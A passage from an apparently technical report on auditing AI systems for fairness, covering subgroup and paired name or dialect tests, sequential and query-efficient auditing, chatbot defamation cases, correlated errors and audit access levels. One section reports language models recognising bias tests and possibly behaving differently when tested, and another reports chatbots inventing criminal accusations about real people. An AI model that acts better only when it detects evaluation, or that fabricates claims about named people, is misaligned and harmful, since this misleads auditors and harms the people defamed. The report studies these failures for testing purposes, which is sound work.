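The number of possible subgroups grows quickly with the number of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible subgroups, because a subgroup can require a yes, require a no or ignore each one. Most would contain too few people to measure. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) proved in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that finding out whether any subgroup in a large family suffers unequal errors is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a standard machine-learning problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution in the worst case.

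Testers can still search, imperfectly, for subgroups with high error rates, for example by training a second model to predict the first one's errors from people's characteristics. If the search finds a subgroup, the tester should confirm the gap on new data, since a search through thousands of subgroups will always turn up some gaps by chance. If it finds nothing, a badly treated subgroup may still exist. A sensible plan is to choose a few combinations of characteristics in advance, based on the harm that errors would do, and to label anything found by searching as a lead.

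### When nobody recorded the groups

Many companies don't record their customers' or applicants' ethnicity or disability, and outside testers often have even less information. Testers can ask people, as the British test did, or infer these characteristics from other data. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and leaves out countries with a lot of recent migration, such as the United States, Britain and France. Its figures for women born in West Africa may not hold for Black women born in London or Chicago.

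Guessing people's group from their names and addresses introduces errors. If two equally large groups have true miss rates of 10% and 5%, and the method wrongly assigns a fifth of each group to the other, the measured rates will be 9% and 6%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to three, and detecting it takes about 1,200 actual positives per group instead of 430.

The tester can also overestimate the gap. A method that relies on postcodes to infer race will mostly identify Black people who live in mainly Black areas. If a lender's system treats applicants from those areas worse, the tester will overstate the system's errors for Black applicants as a whole. To correct for this, the tester needs a sample of people who have stated their own group, which shows how often the method is wrong and whether its mistakes correlate with the system's.

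### Testing over time and with fewer queries

Because deployed systems keep changing, Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditors should monitor them continuously and keep estimating the risk that a system has broken a set limit. Ordinary significance tests don't suit this kind of monitoring, because an auditor who checks the results every week and stops at the first significant gap will eventually find one even in a perfectly fair system.

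*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that stays valid however often the auditor checks the results. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and looks at cases in pairs, one from each group. Before seeing each pair, the auditor bets on which group will have the error. The money is then multiplied by 1 + λ(*x* − *y*), where *x* is 1 for an error in the first group and 0 for a correct answer, *y* is the same for the second group, and λ is the stake, positive for a bet on the first group and negative for a bet on the second. With a stake of 0.2, an error in the first group alone turns £1 into £1.20, and an error in the second alone turns it into 80p. If the two error rates are equal, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. An auditor who reaches £20 can therefore stop and report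 a gap at the 5% level.

Auditors can also run short of queries, because companies charge for them or limit their number. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method that chooses the most informative queries. It compares how well a system ranks cases in two groups, meaning how often it scores an actual positive above an actual negative. After a first batch of queries, the auditor trains two small models. Both must roughly reproduce all the scores seen so far, but one makes the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between these two values. The auditor then queries the cases on which the two models disagree most, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

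Hartmann and colleagues tried BAFA on a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased. On average, BAFA needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for a random sample balanced by group. On GPT-4.1-mini, which they asked to guess people's occupations from short biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. When an error of 0.05 was acceptable, the reduction on GPT-4.1-mini was small, from 212 queries to 148.

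The 41-fold reduction in queries on the hate-speech detector is a best case, because the researchers had built in a gap of about 0.14. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate accurate to 0.02 might barely distinguish it from zero. The method's range was also less reliable for GPT-4.1-mini, because the small models differ so much from it. Training the small models repeatedly takes a lot of computing power, which small organisations may not have. BAFA reduces only the number of queries, so the auditor still needs a large pool of cases, about 50,000 in each experiment, with the right answer and the person's group already known.

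### When the labels are biased

The most serious objection to all these methods is that the answers treated as correct may be wrong, and more often for some groups than others. Suppose 100 older applicants are suitable for a job, but the managers who labelled the test set marked 25 of them as unsuitable out of prejudice. An AI screen trained on the same managers' past decisions rejects those 25 and five others. Its true miss rate is 30%, but by the managers' labels it misses only five of 75, or about 7%, and a tester would pass it. Hartmann and colleagues biased the hate-speech detector in the BAFA experiment by reversing training labels on comments about marginalised groups. The detector would likewise have looked far better if they had tested it against labels reversed in the same way.

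The objection is weaker where the right answer is a plain fact, such as whether two photos show the same person. Records can still be wrong, though. Grother points out that if one person is in a database under two identities, a correct match looks like a false one. The objection is much stronger for suitability, offensiveness or future crime, where the label is someone's judgment or the record of an institution's decisions.

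Because labels can be biased, a tester should check them as well as the system. The tester can have several people, including members of the affected group, relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels, and then recalculate the error rates. Where better evidence exists, the tester should use it, such as the later job performance of people who were hired instead of a manager's first impression of them. If the gap in error rates between groups changes a lot with the choice of labels, the tester should report both results.

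## Paired tests that change only the sign of group membership

A paired test submits the same case twice, changes only a detail that suggests which group the person belongs to, and compares the results. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, so biased labels can't distort the comparison. If a hiring screen passes a résumé under one name and rejects it under another, the applicant's qualifications can't explain the difference.

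### From housing tests to résumés

*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) traces paired testing to the American civil rights movement. Two people who looked and behaved alike but differed in a trait such as race would apply for the same home or job, and researchers compared how the landlord or employer treated them.

Two résumés are easier to match than two people. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented résumés, randomly assigning each a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. The callback rate was 50% higher for white-sounding names (roughly 9.7% against 6.5%). According to J-PAL, a research network that studies poverty, stronger résumés brought 30% more callbacks under white-sounding names but no significant increase under African-American-sounding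 names.

### Running the test on a language model

The tester writes a template, such as a question about what salary to offer a lawyer, with a blank for the name. The tester then fills the blank with names from each group and sends each version to the model in a fresh conversation. The tester uses several names per group, because with only one it's impossible to tell whether the model is reacting to the group or to that particular name. In a dialect test, the tester follows the same steps but rewrites a whole passage instead of filling in a blank.

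Language models can also give different answers to the same request. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an experiment on clinical AI in which re-running an unchanged prompt altered the recommended action in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases, depending on the model. A tester should therefore submit every version many times and measure how often the answer changes when the name stays the same, a rate called the noise floor.

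In a hypothetical example, a tester submits each of 1,000 résumés to an AI screening tool twice, once under a typically white name and once under a typically Black name.

| | Black name: interview | Black name: rejection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White name: interview | 400 | 42 |
| White name: rejection | 18 | 540 |

The screen gave the same answer to both versions of 940 résumés. Of the other 60, it favoured the white name 42 times and the Black name 18 times, so the gap in selection rates is (42 − 18) ÷ 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points. McNemar's test shows how unusual that split would be if each of the 60 were equally likely to go either way:

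χ² = (|42 − 18| − 1)² ÷ (42 + 18) = 8.8

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and one of 8.8 would arise by luck about 0.3% of the time.

Suppose the screen also changes its answer on 5% of résumés when the tester resubmits them under the same name. Most of the 60 disagreements are then probably noise, and a report that "the name changed 6% of decisions" would be misleading. But noise is equally likely to favour either group, so it can't easily explain a split of 42 to 18. Pairing also requires much less data than comparing two separate sets of applicants, which by the earlier sample-size formula would take about 6,700 applicants in each set to detect the same gap reliably.

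### Names and dialect in 2024

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked GPT-4 for advice about a named person in five kinds of situation: buying something from the person, making them a job offer, and predicting an election, a chess match or a sports draft. The researchers wrote 42 templates, filled each with 40 names and repeated every combination 100 times, for 168,000 answers. They asked for numbers rather than a yes or no because small differences show up more easily in a price than in a decision.

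GPT-4 suggested lower opening offers for a bicycle or a car when the seller had a typically Black name. Black women's names fared worst across the scenarios other than sports. Basketball was the only consistent exception, with predictions that favoured Black players. Five other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, produced similar results.

The gaps depended heavily on what else the prompt contained. Offers for a car became virtually identical when the prompt gave its market value. Descriptive details reduced the gaps less reliably. In prompts about a house, they introduced a racial gap, and some of GPT-4's replies contained the assumption that a white person lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. A business that uses a chatbot to suggest prices could therefore reduce the gaps by supplying a good reference figure, but adding description might widen them.

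Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used dialect as the sign of group membership in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, paired each with a translation into standard American English, and asked models about the person who wrote each version. The prompts never mentioned race. A second set of tweets was more realistic but had no matching translations. The two sets gave similar results, and the main figures combine them.

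The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In imaginary trials where the tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

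When the prompts asked about African Americans openly, GPT-4's strongest associations were positive, including "brilliant" and "intelligent". When only dialect signaled race, they included "suspicious" and "ignorant". Training on human feedback had improved the open associations but not the hidden ones. The conviction rates are weak evidence about real decisions, because courts don't decide cases from tweets and most of the 12 models were small even by 2024 standards. The contrast between open and hidden associations matters more to testers, because a test that states a person's race can miss a bias that appears in response to dialect.

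### Audits of newer models

In recent hiring tests, the gap against Black names has mostly disappeared or reversed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) combined about 6,000 real job postings with invented applicants, making 24,024 Black–white pairs for each of 14 models. GPT-3.5 favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. In a 2022 field experiment at 108 large American firms, the gap within employers was 1.6 points. The table gives the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points. A positive figure means that white or male applicants got more callbacks.

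| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The largest reversals were 3.01 points in favour of Black names, in a small Llama model, and 5.80 points in favour of women, in Claude 3 Haiku. With a reversed gap, some applicants still lose interviews because of their names. Neither of GPT-5.4-mini's gaps was statistically significant. Gao and colleagues suggest that later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality, but they didn't test this. GPT-3.5 was also their only model from before 2024, and Salinas and colleagues mention earlier audits that had already found models favouring minorities.

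In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of charitable aid decisions, models favoured minority applicants when scoring applicants one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, and did not find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and the gap in hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. A candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as any demographic signal, or more.

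Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to see whether their method would find them. The method measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. Every audit that finds nothing should include a check like this.

Gender gaps in salary estimates are more persistent, at least in older models. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés. On average, every model estimated a higher salary for the male version, by 1% to 2.8%. But the male versions also contained words like "decisive", while the female versions contained words like "empathetic". When both versions used the same descriptions, the name, title and pronouns still raised men's estimates in three of four models told to act as an ordinary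 recruiter, but in only one of the four told to act as a senior expert.

In medicine, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on descriptions of patients in pain, changing the patient's race and sex by stating them or through the name alone. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker, since an earlier round with four models couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in whether a patient was offered them. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male patients got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings.

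Dialect still affects some advice. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. When names signalled race, answers to Black and white users were nearly the same on average. Dialect and explicit labels produced gaps more often, and in GPT-5.2's legal advice some signals favoured Black users while others favoured white users.

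Rankings of models by fairness are therefore unreliable. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten testing tools on ten leading models and finds that the tools rank the models differently. A tester can reasonably expect names to have small effects in a current model, but has to measure the direction of those effects for each model and task.

### What a name signals

A name can suggest wealth, education or nationality as well as race. A model that responds to "Lakisha" may be associating the name with poverty. *AgentFairBench* (2026), another test of AI decisions, warns that Hispanic-sounding names don't isolate race.

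Testers can reduce the problem by choosing names carefully. FairFund-Bench started with full names that survey respondents had rated for race, competence and hard work, and kept 40 with similar ratings for competence and hard work. Average perceived competence ranged only from 3.20 to 3.33 across racial groups, on a five-point scale. Vohra and Ravikiran used the same 40 names. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names in their experiment.

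Any list of names carries associations besides group membership, so it is safer to describe the result as an effect of names. Tonneau and colleagues found that three name lists changed a model's answers in almost the same way (a correlation of about 0.99), while dialect correlated much less with the other signals (about 0.49). A model that shows no bias in a test with names may therefore still show dialect bias. For an applicant who is rejected under one name and would have passed under another, it makes little difference whether the model was reacting to race or to class. Salinas and colleagues accept that their method can't isolate race, and present their results as possible evidence of disparate impact rather than disparate treatment.

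### Test prompts and real conversations

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers who were really hiring, but most AI audits give a model an invented task, often with a one-word answer, and leave out the instructions and filters that an employer would add. These details can change the result. In a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, cited by Keita and colleagues, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context, and interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that assertive wording in a job posting lowered female candidates' scores.

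OpenAI has real conversations to test with, which outside testers lack. For *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, its researchers took requests from actual chats and compared the answers that models gave under different user names. They had another language model look for patterns so that staff didn't have to read private messages. The study covered six models and 66 tasks. OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the differences between names reflected a harmful stereotype. It acknowledged that the study was mainly in English and that a chatbot can infer a user's background from things other than a name. OpenAI's 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5 still listed an evaluation of this kind.

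Testing on real conversations, as OpenAI did, comes much closer to what ChatGPT's users experience than asking a made-up question about a bicycle. But outsiders can't see those conversations, so they can't check how OpenAI chose them or whether the second model, which looked for stereotypes, missed some. Tonneau and colleagues could supply a user's name as ChatGPT receives it, in a line of stored memory, but they had to build their requests from a research collection of 501 prompts. Ideally, a company would let outsiders run their own names and measures on a protected sample of real requests. Until then, testers can use real job postings, as Gao and colleagues did, and try several wordings of each request.

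### When a difference is an error

If two résumés that differ only in a sign of group membership get different answers, one answer must be wrong, because the applicant is either suitable or not. The test doesn't show which answer is wrong, and the argument works only where group membership should make no difference. Tonneau and colleagues therefore asked only questions such as whether to see a doctor about symptoms that call for the same advice whatever the patient's race or sex.

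Advice that depends on a person's circumstances is harder to judge. Salinas and colleagues imagine a chatbot that recommends safer investments to users with names associated with minorities, who have less money on average. Some of those users might benefit, but others would get advice that didn't suit them. The researchers argue that a company should at least make such a choice deliberately, after weighing the drawbacks, rather than leave it to the model.

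A hiring screen that ignores names will give the same answer to both résumés in a pair, but it can still reject a much larger share of suitable women than of suitable men, for example by marking down career breaks. Both résumés have the same career break, so the test can't find this fault. To find it, testers need error rates for each group, calculated from real applicants.

### Models that recognise the test

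A model may behave better if it detects a test for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four copies of the same application under four names, then showed the models those requests and asked what the requests were for. In 89% of cases the models answered, without a list of options, that the request was a fairness or bias test. The models had ranked all four applicants equally every time. They also did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, but they identified those requests as bias tests just as often, so the ties don't show whether the models were hiding a preference.

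Testers can disguise the comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran mixed strong and weak applications and rotated the names, so that every race appeared equally often at each level of quality. The models then described only 2% of the requests as bias tests, and the racial gaps were still not significant. But in FairFund-Bench, disguising the comparison made the gaps several times larger. A tester should run both versions and, if a gap appears only in the disguised version, rely on the disguised version.

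## Errors that fall on particular individuals

A group's error rate can look acceptable while a few of its members bear all the harm. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues give an example in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), in which three companies consider the same ten qualified candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of them, a false negative rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two people, those two are left without a job. If the rejections don't overlap, every candidate is still accepted by at least two companies.

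Averages also hide errors that affect individuals. For example, a chatbot may falsely accuse a named person, or a model may make a decision about someone that would have gone the other way if the developer had retrained it on slightly different data.

### False statements about named people

ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI broke the accuracy rule in the GDPR, the European data protection law. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but a noyb lawyer quoted in Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* says a small disclaimer doesn't excuse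 spreading false information. The authority does not appear to have published a decision.

The public evidence in Holmen's case is limited. The Decoder, a technology news site, couldn't reproduce the accusation with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. noyb released a screenshot of the answer but not the whole conversation, so outsiders can't tell whether Holmen's earlier questions influenced the answer. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off and that other accounts could get the same answer, but it hasn't shared proof.

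In the United States, people have sued for defamation instead. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and it wrongly described Walters as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, on several grounds that Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains. The journalist knew that ChatGPT invented things and didn't believe the answer. Walters couldn't show that OpenAI had been careless, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. The court also held that a company isn't negligent merely because it knows its product can make mistakes.

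Two later claimants have got further, both against Google. The activist Robby Starbuck had already settled a similar case against Meta, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). He then sued Google because its Bard chatbot had falsely accused him of sexual assault. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and he says the chatbot told him so. The judge declined to rule this theory out before seeing evidence. A tester should give it little weight, because the chatbot could have made up this explanation as well as the accusations.

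The other claimant is James Keene, an author who says he is a former FBI operative. His case concerns AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results. A federal judge in Illinois let part of it proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). He alleges that in May 2025 the summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained that month and says Google apologised privately. According to the complaint, the summaries still included the life sentence in June 2026, and by September they described him as a former drug "kingpin". He has not proved these claims, and Google had not answered the amended complaint by mid-October.

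A Munich court has also ruled against Google over AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams (*Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*). Google disputes the ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The claimants were businesses, so the case may be of limited help to private individuals.

Walters argued that OpenAI knew its product made mistakes in general, whereas Keene argues that Google knew about false statements concerning him and failed to stop them. If courts accept Keene's argument, dated tests run before and after a complaint could become important evidence.

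### Measuring how often it happens

One verified case shows that a system can fail this way, but not how often. Holmen's case became known because the answer was shocking. Nobody counted the people who asked ChatGPT about themselves and got a correct reply, or those who never saw the answers it gave other people about them, so the error rate could be one answer in a thousand or one in a hundred million.

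A tester can estimate how often a chatbot makes false statements about individuals by asking it about volunteers. Each volunteer first supplies facts that the tester can check. The tester then asks the chatbot about each person many times, in fresh conversations with memory turned off, and marks every statement as true, false or impossible to verify. The tester should report results for neutral questions ("Who is this person?") separately from results for leading ones ("What crimes did this person commit?"), because a leading question may itself prompt a false answer. The tester should also record the date, the chatbot's version and whether it could search the web.

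Rare errors take many queries to find. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses a particular person of a crime in one answer out of 200. A tester who asks 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing no accusation (0.995¹⁰⁰), and needs about 600 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Yet if 10,000 people ask about that person, about 50 will read the accusation. A few failed attempts to reproduce the answer Holmen reported are therefore weak evidence against his account, especially if the product had changed in the meantime.

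A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between covering more people and asking more queries about each one. Asking a chatbot 600 times about one volunteer gives a good estimate for that volunteer only. Asking a few times about each of several hundred volunteers is a better way to estimate how many people the chatbot defames. The volunteers should include people with little presence online and people who share a name with a criminal, since a panel of well-documented professionals could make the chatbot look safer than it is.

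### What a person can find out alone

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them and where the data came from, and the company must normally respond within a month. They can also have inaccurate data corrected. If a company makes an important decision about someone entirely by automated means, it must explain the logic in meaningful terms. The United States has no general law like this, although Americans can see and dispute their credit reports.

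These rights work best when a system relies on stored records. A rejected borrower might discover that the lender had the wrong income on file. The hiring company pymetrics scores job applicants on how they play online games and reuses most of an applicant's results for up to 330 days when they apply for other jobs. An applicant who obtained those records could find that one bad session led to several rejections.

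They work less well with chatbots. A chatbot may produce a false statement only when somebody asks a question, so a copy of the stored data might not contain it. Correcting one source document doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The person can still ask for a correction and then repeat the test with varied questions, since the false statement may change. Keene alleges that Google's summaries changed from one false description to another, in which case a search for the original sentence would have missed the later ones.

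An individual request doesn't reveal how the system treated anyone else, so it can't show whether an error is common or falls mostly on one group. Volunteers can pool the replies they receive, which would give testers a useful list of faults to investigate. But people who already suspect a mistake are the most likely to join, so the pooled replies would give a poor estimate of the error rate.

### People whom every system fails

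If one bank's software wrongly rejects someone, that person can try another bank, but this doesn't help if every bank's software makes the same mistake. Suppose three systems each make errors on 10% of people. If the errors are independent, the share of people whom all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is 10 in 10,000. If all three fail exactly the same people, the share is 10%, or 1,000 in 10,000. Each system's error rate is 10% in both cases.

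Toups and colleagues compared how often systems failed on the same input with how often they would if their errors were independent. They used records of commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, collected between 2020 and 2022. The systems judged whether text was positive or negative, recognised spoken commands or classified facial expressions. The table shows four of the eleven test sets. The expected share of inputs that all three systems get wrong is the product of their error rates.

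| Test set | Error rates of the three systems | Expected to fail on all three | Failed on all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping reviews | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Facial expressions | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |

For shopping reviews, joint failures were about 43 times as common as they would be if the systems' errors were independent. Improving one system did little to reduce them. On average, cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of those a system could have improved on, but only 10% of its actual improvement. In one set of reviews, Amazon's error rate fell by 2.5 percentage points from 2020 to 2021, but its system created 78 new joint failures while fixing 78 old ones.

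Some cases, such as muffled recordings, are hard for any system, so errors shouldn't be expected to be fully independent. Toups and colleagues found that this explains part of the overlap. To explain all of it, about a quarter of the cases would have to be around 3.5 times as hard as the average. But the systems also failed together more often than chance predicts on photos of faces whose expressions human labellers agreed on. Comparison with independence is a good way to detect overlap, but it can't separate difficult cases from weaknesses that the systems share, such as those from similar training data.

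The overlap between models' errors can also differ between groups. On 656 photos of skin lesions, two diagnostic models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than chance predicts for patients with the darkest skin, and slightly less often than chance predicts for those with the lightest. Two dermatologists agreed with each other more than the models did, in both right and wrong answers, but the overlap between their errors didn't vary significantly with skin tone. A second model's opinion may therefore be less useful to a dark-skinned patient, which the models' separate error rates wouldn't show.

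An outsider can run this test by giving several vendors' systems the same cases with known answers. Suppose three systems each fail on 100 of 1,000 cases. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together on about one case, and the chance of five or more such cases would be less than 0.4%. A moderate sample is therefore enough, but the tester needs access to every vendor's system, which is easy to get for chatbots and hard to get for hiring screens.

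*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% for all ten, more than chance would predict. Some of this overlap in rejections arose because 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. In a simulation where people applied widely, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

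These rejections aren't proven errors, since the data don't show who could have done the jobs. But it's hard to dismiss the 4% as unemployable, because the simulation ran every applicant through every pymetrics model and each applicant passed at least one.

Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten models from ten developers the same invented applicants. The ten raw models all rejected the same 5.6% of applicants. After the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, they all rejected the same 17.3%. This share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age, mainly because of bias against older applicants. The further training also made the models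 better at matching skills to jobs, so some of the agreement probably reflects the applicants' merit. The models were small enough to run on a single chip, and an employer's product may behave differently.

### Decisions that retraining would reverse

A developer trains a model on one sample of past cases, and a slightly different sample would have produced a slightly different model. For most people the change makes no difference, but for some it reverses the decision. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 simple models on different random samples of the COMPAS data on reoffending and compared the predictions for two people. All 100 predicted that the first person would reoffend. For the second, the models split about evenly, so the prediction would depend on which model a court used.

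They measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. If *B* models produce *B*₀ predictions of "no" and *B*₁ of "yes", then

self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ ÷ [*B*(*B* − 1)]

With 100 models, a unanimous result scores 1, a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.82, and an even split scores just under 0.5. When Cooper and colleagues used a more flexible type of model on the COMPAS data, about half the people scored below 0.7, the score for a split of roughly 82 to 18. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, so their predictions were close to coin flips. The pattern was almost the same across racial groups, so a comparison of group averages would have missed it.

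These were research models trained on COMPAS data, not the program that Northpointe sold to courts, so the figures don't show how many of its actual scores were arbitrary. Self-consistency doesn't measure accuracy either, because 100 models can agree on a wrong answer. An arbitrary decision also may not be an error at all. If two equally good applicants compete for one job, a coin flip may be as fair as any other way to choose. The stronger complaint is that the decision-maker sees a definite prediction and doesn't know it was arbitrary. If many employers use the same model, the applicant also gets the same arbitrary result from all of them.

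Cooper and colleagues propose combining many models and declining to predict when they disagree too much. On a standard set of income data, the simplest version of this method cut the error rate from 17% to 8% for the people it still classified. Somebody else must decide the remaining cases. With a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, the method would leave almost half the people in the COMPAS data unclassified.

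They also found that most gaps in error rates between groups nearly vanished when they averaged over many models, and concluded that much reported unfairness comes from testing only one or a few. This is a fair warning to researchers who compare training methods, but less of a defence for a company that deploys a system. The people that system judges face one particular model, and a gap in its errors affects them even if retraining might have removed it.

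Retraining the deployed model requires the company's data and code, which outsiders rarely have. They can train substitute models on public records, as Cooper and colleagues did, to learn how predictable the outcome is in general. They can also submit a fixed set of cases again after each update. An update may include deliberate improvements as well as chance variation, so a changed decision warrants further checks but doesn't prove arbitrariness. As in a paired test, chatbot testers first need to know how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated.

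### The privacy cost

Tests on real people can harm the people they are meant to protect. Each query about a named person gives that name to the company, which may store it. The answers may contain false accusations or private facts, and a tester who publishes them spreads them further. Sending one person's job application to five vendors creates five more copies of it. A volunteer's consent doesn't cover relatives who appear in the answers, as Holmen's children did in the false story about him.

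Testing with invented people avoids most of these problems and is good enough for some purposes. Bone and colleagues built their applicants from statistics on real careers and could publish every prompt. A tester can also make up a name, check that nobody well known has it, and ask a chatbot about it to see whether the chatbot invents a criminal record. But tests with invented people can't measure how often a chatbot is wrong about real people, and public figures are a poor substitute for ordinary people because so much more has been written about them.

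Using a panel of volunteers is justified for that question if the tester explains the risks, lets people withdraw, keeps the raw answers private and publishes only totals. Testing private individuals without their consent is much harder to justify. A tester who finds a serious false claim about someone outside the panel should tell that person and the company before deciding whether to publish anything.

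## How much access a test needs

Different tests need very different things from a company. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot the same question under two names, but calculating a lender's error rates requires knowing who repaid. An auditor can have a great deal of one kind of access and none of another, though debates about access often treat it as one scale from less to more.

### What the auditor can see

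In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe four main kinds of access. For a hiring screen, they would work like this:

- With black-box access, the auditor submits applications and sees only the results, such as "interview" or "reject".
- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees something of what lies behind each result, such as the applicant's score. For a chatbot, it might be the probability of each word in a reply.
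- With white-box access, the auditor sees the whole model. This includes its weights (the numbers that training sets), its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a case) and its gradients, which show how small changes would alter the result. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further.
- With outside-the-box access, the auditor gets information about how the company built and uses the model, such as training data, source code, design documents and internal test results.

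Logs and outcome records also matter for group-specific errors. Logs list the real applicants the system judged and what it decided about each. Outcome records cover what happened to those people later, such as how well they did the job. The employer usually holds these records, not the developer, so a developer that shares all of the model's weights may still be unable to tell the auditor whether a rejected applicant was suitable.

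### The argument against relying on outputs

Casper and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can try every possible input. Auditors have to guess which ones will reveal a fault, so they can miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. Trying inputs can prove that a system has a fault but, without further assumptions, can't prove that it has none.

A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have a bias that the chosen inputs don't reveal. A developer that knows what the test contains can also correct the system's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

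Auditors also learn little about the causes of errors from outputs alone. An auditor who sees only a chatbot's final replies can't examine its filter separately from its model. Asking the chatbot to explain a reply doesn't solve this, because the explanation may not match how it produced the reply. A company that doesn't know the cause can retrain the model on the bad examples, but this may not fix the problem.

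Deeper access helps with each of these difficulties. Gradients let an auditor calculate which changes to an input are likely to cause a failure. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that safety training has only suppressed. Documents help the auditor decide what to test. For example, if an unrepresentative group rated a chatbot's answers during training, the auditor can test for that group's biases.

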